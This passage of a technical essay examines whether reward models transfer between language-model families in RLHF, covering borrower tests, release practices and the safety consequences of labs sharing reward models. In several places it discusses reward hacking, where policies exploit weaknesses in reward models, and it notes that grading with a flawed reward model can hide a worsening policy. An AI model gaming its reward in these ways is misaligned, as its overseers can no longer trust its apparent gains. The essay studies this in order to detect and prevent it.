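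This makes both good and bad results from a borrowed reward model harder to interpret. A policy can fail to improve even with a perfect reward, so a failure does not show that the borrowed model is at fault. A policy can also improve with a meaningless reward, so the 2026 version of *Spurious Rewards* recommends such rewards as a control. None of the cross-family successes above included one. Malik and colleagues came close when they trained with the spoiled reward model that scored slightly below chance, and their policy's performance barely changed. Best-of-N results do not need this control, because picking answers at random cannot raise average quality.

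### Conditions that the successes share

| Condition | Supporting evidence | Tested or inferred |
|---|---|---|
| The policy is ready to learn the task | Mao and colleagues; Shao and colleagues | Tested, but only with automatic checks and substitutes for them |
| The reward model only has to rank answers | Malik and colleagues; DPO on Mistral 7B | Tested with the same reward models in PPO and best-of-16, on one policy |
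| The scorer has its own scoring layer | Lin and colleagues | Tested against DPO scorers on models of 2 to 7 billion parameters |
| Training prompts resemble the reward model's own data | *Reuse Your Rewards*; *Nemotron-Cascade* | Partly tested; Nvidia saw instability with unfamiliar prompts |
| The reward model's base can handle the policy's language and subject | *Reuse Your Rewards* | Inferred; every reward model had a multilingual base |
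| The policy stays fairly close to its starting point | *Reuse Your Rewards* | Inferred from short runs with low KL divergence |

Meeting these conditions does not guarantee success. Malik and colleagues' Llama-based reward models had their own scoring layers, familiar prompts and a capable base model, and the policy was ready for training. They still barely improved the policy when used in PPO, which requires more than a ranking of responses.

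## What should developers share, and how can a borrower test what they receive?

Malik and colleagues conclude from their PPO runs that developers should fit the recipe behind a high-scoring reward model into their own pipeline instead of using the checkpoint. Many teams can do this at 8 billion parameters if the preference data is public. A team with only a checkpoint can still learn a lot about whether it suits their policy before a full training run. The tests below are based on experiments with policies of 1 to 8 billion parameters, while the released models have up to 550 billion.

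### What a usable recipe contains

A borrower who reuses a reward model's recipe has to replace the starting checkpoint with one from their own policy's lineage. In the PPO runs, the reward model with the highest benchmark score started from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and barely improved the Tülu policy, so an exact copy would barely improve it either. When Malik and colleagues kept that model's data and settings but started from Tülu 3 8B SFT, the benchmark score fell by about five points, but the policy improved far more.

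The training settings matter too, and they interact. With the Tülu data and a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁶, a second pass through the data raised the RewardBench 2 score from 60.0 to 63.5, but at 2 × 10⁻⁵ it lowered the score from 55.6 to 52.9. If a recipe lists only the data, the borrower has to search for good settings again. A recipe also needs the implementation details that outside teams otherwise have to work out from code, such as the chat template and the token at which to read the score.

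One pass of training for an 8-billion-parameter reward model took 64 GPU-hours on H100 data-centre GPUs. Each 70-billion-parameter reward model took 1,280 GPU-hours. At 2.50 dollars per GPU-hour, that comes to 160 and 3,200 dollars. New human preference data costs far more, so whether a small team can follow a recipe depends mainly on whether the developers release the data with it.

Each PPO run took two days on 16 GPUs, or 768 GPU-hours. That is twelve times the compute for one pass of reward model training, so testing a borrowed checkpoint once takes more compute than training a matched reward model on public data. Borrowing a checkpoint saves money mainly when its training data is private or the model is very large.

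### What developers release

Fully open projects publish nearly everything needed to rerun each stage. According to the *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026), AMD's Instella-MoE, a 16-billion-parameter language model, comes with checkpoints from every major training stage, data mixtures, settings, training code and evaluation protocols. Its preference stage uses DPO, which needs no separate reward model, so a team that wants one would have to train its own.

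The Allen Institute for AI also counts its own models as fully open in *Olmo 3* (2025). Two lines of post-training start from the same 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 base model, one for explicit reasoning and one for conversation. *Represented but misread* (2026) lists a supervised fine-tuning checkpoint for each. A researcher could build a reward model from each line, then train each line's policy with each reward model in turn. Malik and colleagues could not do this with a single policy.

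Alongside *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), NVIDIA released the model's base and final weights, post-training data, recipes and the generative reward model it had used for RLHF. It has also open-sourced its post-training software (*NVIDIA Nemotron 3*, 2025). But few teams could run this reward model, because it is built on Ultra, which has 550 billion parameters. At two bytes per parameter, its weights alone would fill 14 GPUs with 80 gigabytes of memory each.

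NVIDIA built the reward models for two earlier policies, described in *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) and *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), on Qwen3-235B, a language model from Alibaba. For Ultra, it switched to the policy's own fine-tuned checkpoint because, it says, larger policies increasingly exploit weaknesses in reward models, particularly smaller or less capable ones. It increased the reward model's size and training data at the same time, so the switch is not evidence that matching the reward model to the policy helped.

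NVIDIA later adapted the Ultra reward model for a 120-billion-parameter policy in *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) by training a new variant that reasons more briefly. This variant compared each of the policy's answers with a fixed answer from Google's Gemma 4 31B, and NVIDIA averaged its scores on separate written criteria instead of using its overall score. The list of released checkpoints does not include the new variant.

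Closed laboratories have shared much less. Anthropic, which keeps the weights of its Claude models private, released the HH-RLHF preference data in 2022 but not the reward models it had trained on the data. OpenAI's 2020 summarisation release included some trained weights, but only for a research system. Neither release lets an outsider examine a reward model behind a current Claude or GPT model.

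A borrower also needs to know which policies a developer has trained with a reward model, and how well the training worked. NVIDIA names the policies, but its accounts of chat training for Ultra and 3.5 Super don't compare the reward model with another or report trying it on another developer's policy. For Nano's reward model, NVIDIA reports rising scores on RM-Bench, JudgeBench and an internal test, all of which measure the reward model's accuracy.

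Malik and colleagues report PPO results on one named policy for each reward model they tried, but a borrower who looked only at the leaderboard would miss these results. One of the reward models they released scores 72.8 on RewardBench 2, yet it has the same base model and training data as two that barely improved the Tülu policy.

Developers could fix much of this by adding a few lines to each reward model's documentation. They could report the starting checkpoint, the policies they trained with the reward model, the algorithm and β they used, and the results, including failures. They could also give the average and spread of the model's scores on a public set of answers, which would help a borrower choose β.

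### Scoring the policy's own answers

No one has tested the procedure below as a whole, and each step relies on separate studies. It starts with the checks that need the fewest resources, so that a borrower can reject an unsuitable reward model early.

The borrower first samples answers from the policy they want to train, using the prompts they plan to train on. *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used 16 answers to each of 200 prompts. The borrower then scores every answer with both the borrowed reward model and a matched one, which they can train on public data, starting from the same checkpoint as their policy.

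To compare reward variance, the borrower calculates the variance of the 16 scores for each prompt, averages it over prompts, and divides by the variance of all 3,200 scores. This gives the share of the spread that can guide training. If the borrowed model's share is much lower than the matched model's, training may be slow. But variance has not predicted real improvement reliably enough to justify rejecting a reward model on this basis alone.

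The same scores can also show which habits a new reward model is likely to encourage. For any feature that the borrower can measure, such as length or the number of headings, Wang and colleagues predict the change in its average from

$$\Delta s \;\approx\; \kappa\;\mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{Cov}_x(f,\; r_{\text{new}} - r_{\text{old}})\big]$$

where *f* is the feature, the covariance is taken over answers to the same prompt, and κ depends mainly on the learning rate and the number of training steps. If the new reward model scores long answers higher than the old one does, relative to short answers to the same prompt, the covariance is positive and the policy should write longer answers. The two reward models need to be on a common scale.

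Wang and colleagues tested this on a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen policy. They trained eight altered reward models that rewarded headings, lists, closing summaries or lists of resources more or less than the original did, and fixed their forecasts before training any policies. They excluded two of the eight from the main analysis because answers grew until many hit the length limit. For the other six, the forecasts were right about the direction of all 20 changes for which they were consistent across starting policies. They also explained 82% of the size of the changes in headings, lists and length after about 200 steps.

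The forecast also worked for ordinary replacements. Wang and colleagues replaced the original reward model, trained on only 3,000 pairs, with three others trained on more data, and the forecast explained 66% of the changes. Two of the replacements were trained on 20,000 pairs each, one built on a Qwen model and the other on a Llama model. Both improved the Qwen policy, as measured by two stronger reward models, but the Qwen-based one improved it more. That fits the idea that matching helps, though it is a single comparison and the two replacements may differ in other ways.

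### Comparing rankings with fresh labels

A borrower can use variance and covariance to see what a reward model will encourage. To learn whether people would want it, the borrower needs people, or a trusted judge, to compare pairs of the policy's answers.

A borrower should test a reward model on pairs of answers to the same prompt. A model that scores all answers to easy questions high and all answers to hard ones low can agree well with human ratings overall, yet be useless for choosing between two answers to one question. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) makes this distinction for language models used as judges. Overall agreement may be enough for ranking whole systems, but picking the best answer to a prompt requires a test that compares answers to the same prompt.

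Suppose the borrower collects 400 labelled pairs, each from a different prompt, and a reward model agrees with 65% of the labels. The 95% margin of error is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.65 \times 0.35}{400}} \approx 0.047$$

or about 4.7 points either way. The margin for the difference between two reward models is wider, at about 6.7 points if their errors are unrelated. A result of 66% for one and 59% for the other, about the gap between the best and worst learned reward models in Razin and colleagues' Pythia experiment, is therefore just enough to separate them. But if the true gap is seven points, chance will still hide it in nearly half of such tests. Detecting it 80% of the time would take about 750 pairs.

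The borrower can measure the difference between the two reward models more precisely if they make many of the same mistakes. When both score the same pairs, only the pairs that exactly one model ranks correctly affect the measured difference. If these make up 25% of a 400-pair test, the margin of error for the difference falls to 4.9 points, and the test will detect a seven-point gap about 80% of the time.

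Label errors make a difference in accuracy harder to detect. If 20% of the labels are wrong at random, true accuracies of 66% and 59% will appear as about 59.6% and 55.4%. The gap shrinks from 7 points to 4.2, and the borrower needs nearly three times as many pairs to detect it.

If the borrowed reward model will only pick the best of several answers or label pairs for DPO, the borrower can stop here.

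### A short training trial

Testing a reward model for PPO requires a trial training run, because reward models that rank answers equally well can still train policies very differently. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) compared an ordinary Bradley-Terry reward model with two alternatives. All three gave similar results in best-of-N sampling, but when each was used to train a 1-billion-parameter policy with PPO, reward hacking quickly made the two alternatives' policies worse.

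In the trial, the borrower trains the same starting policy with the borrowed reward model and with the matched one, using the same prompts and random seeds. The borrower should put both models' scores on a common scale or tune β separately for each, so that neither has an advantage just because its KL penalty is weaker. A third run with random rewards would show how much of any improvement comes from training itself rather than from the reward model.

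The trial also has to be long enough. The ranking of Wang and colleagues' six altered reward models by resistance to reward hacking nearly reversed between steps 25 and 200 (correlation −0.77). The three ordinary replacements kept their order, so short trials are not always misleading. The reversal seems linked to how far the policies moved, and they moved furthest when the altered reward model valued headings less than before. A borrower should therefore track the KL divergence and be wary of an early result if one policy is moving much faster than the other.

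Policy results can also depend on when training stops. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) compares two 4-billion-parameter reward models that reason before judging, one trained for the task and one used off the shelf. The policy trained with the first peaked at 803 Elo points but fell to 501 by step 460, when the policy trained with the second was at 542. Borrowers should compare policies throughout training and decide in advance how they will choose the final checkpoint.

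People should judge at least some of the final answers. On NVIDIA's internal chat benchmark, which uses Gemini as the judge, Nemotron 3.5 Super scores 52.7 and the older Ultra scores 34.3. In early results from Text Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers, the models are about level, with style-adjusted scores of 1,420 for Super and 1,426 for Ultra. The models differ in much more than their reward models, but a developer relying only on the automatic judge would have seen a large improvement in chat that does not appear in people's votes.

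At the scale of Malik and colleagues' experiments, running both reward models with three seeds each would take about 4,600 GPU-hours, or $11,500 at the price assumed above. A small team may reasonably skip the comparison and train a matched reward model.

### Consequences for safety work

One laboratory might want to use another's safety reward model, which gives high scores to answers that refuse dangerous requests and help with harmless ones. If such checkpoints transfer badly, the borrowing laboratory would first have to adapt the model to its own policy and test the result. It could more safely use the original to choose among finished answers or to label pairs of answers.

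Retesting for safety takes more answers than the accuracy test, because the failures that matter may be rare. If a trained policy gives no unsafe answers in 400 attempts, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 0.75%, at 95% confidence. Ruling out a rate above one in 1,000 at the same confidence takes about 3,000 attempts without a failure, and the result applies only to the kinds of request tested.

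Even a safety reward model that worked with every policy would reflect its developer's view of what to refuse. Malik and colleagues left several categories of request out of their safety benchmark, including subjective questions, because developers disagree about the right response. NVIDIA's recent reward models partly avoid this problem by taking written principles as input along with the answers. NVIDIA says it used such principles to guide Nemotron 3 Super on safety topics, and that for Ultra they made it possible to change the reward model's criteria without retraining it. Laboratories could share such principles even if they kept their reward models private, though different reward models may apply the same principle differently.

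Small teams also gain less from open releases than the number of public checkpoints suggests, because they are the least able to retrain a reward model or run repeated PPO trials. They can still use shared data, tests and methods. Running RewardBench 2 on an 8-billion-parameter reward model takes about eight minutes. NVIDIA reused the preference data and reward model training method from Nano in *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026). It also released the weights, training data, a new benchmark and the reinforcement learning recipe for a mathematics model, described in *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026). A similar package for safety training would let other teams rebuild the reward model around their own policies.

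If everyone used the same reward model, everyone would also inherit its mistakes, which is a safety risk. In 2024, Liu and colleagues, who had cleaned the HH-RLHF data, found that alignment researchers often used public reward models without checking them, both to train policies and to grade the results. On the cleaned test sets, with GPT-4's choices as the standard, some of these models did little better than guessing. Beaver-7B ranked only 25% of the pairs in a helpfulness test correctly. If researchers train and grade a policy with the same flawed reward model, the policy can get worse while its grades improve.

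Suppose five laboratories each use a safety reward model that misses 10% of the types of dangerous request. If the models' errors are independent, the chance that all five miss a particular type is one in 100,000. If the laboratories share one model, the chance is one in ten. Each laboratory misses just as many types either way, but with separate models, another laboratory is likely to catch what one misses. In practice, reward models' errors are far from independent, because many models use the same public datasets and inherit preferences from the same few base models. Sharing data therefore also spreads errors, but other teams can inspect and correct a dataset more easily than model weights.
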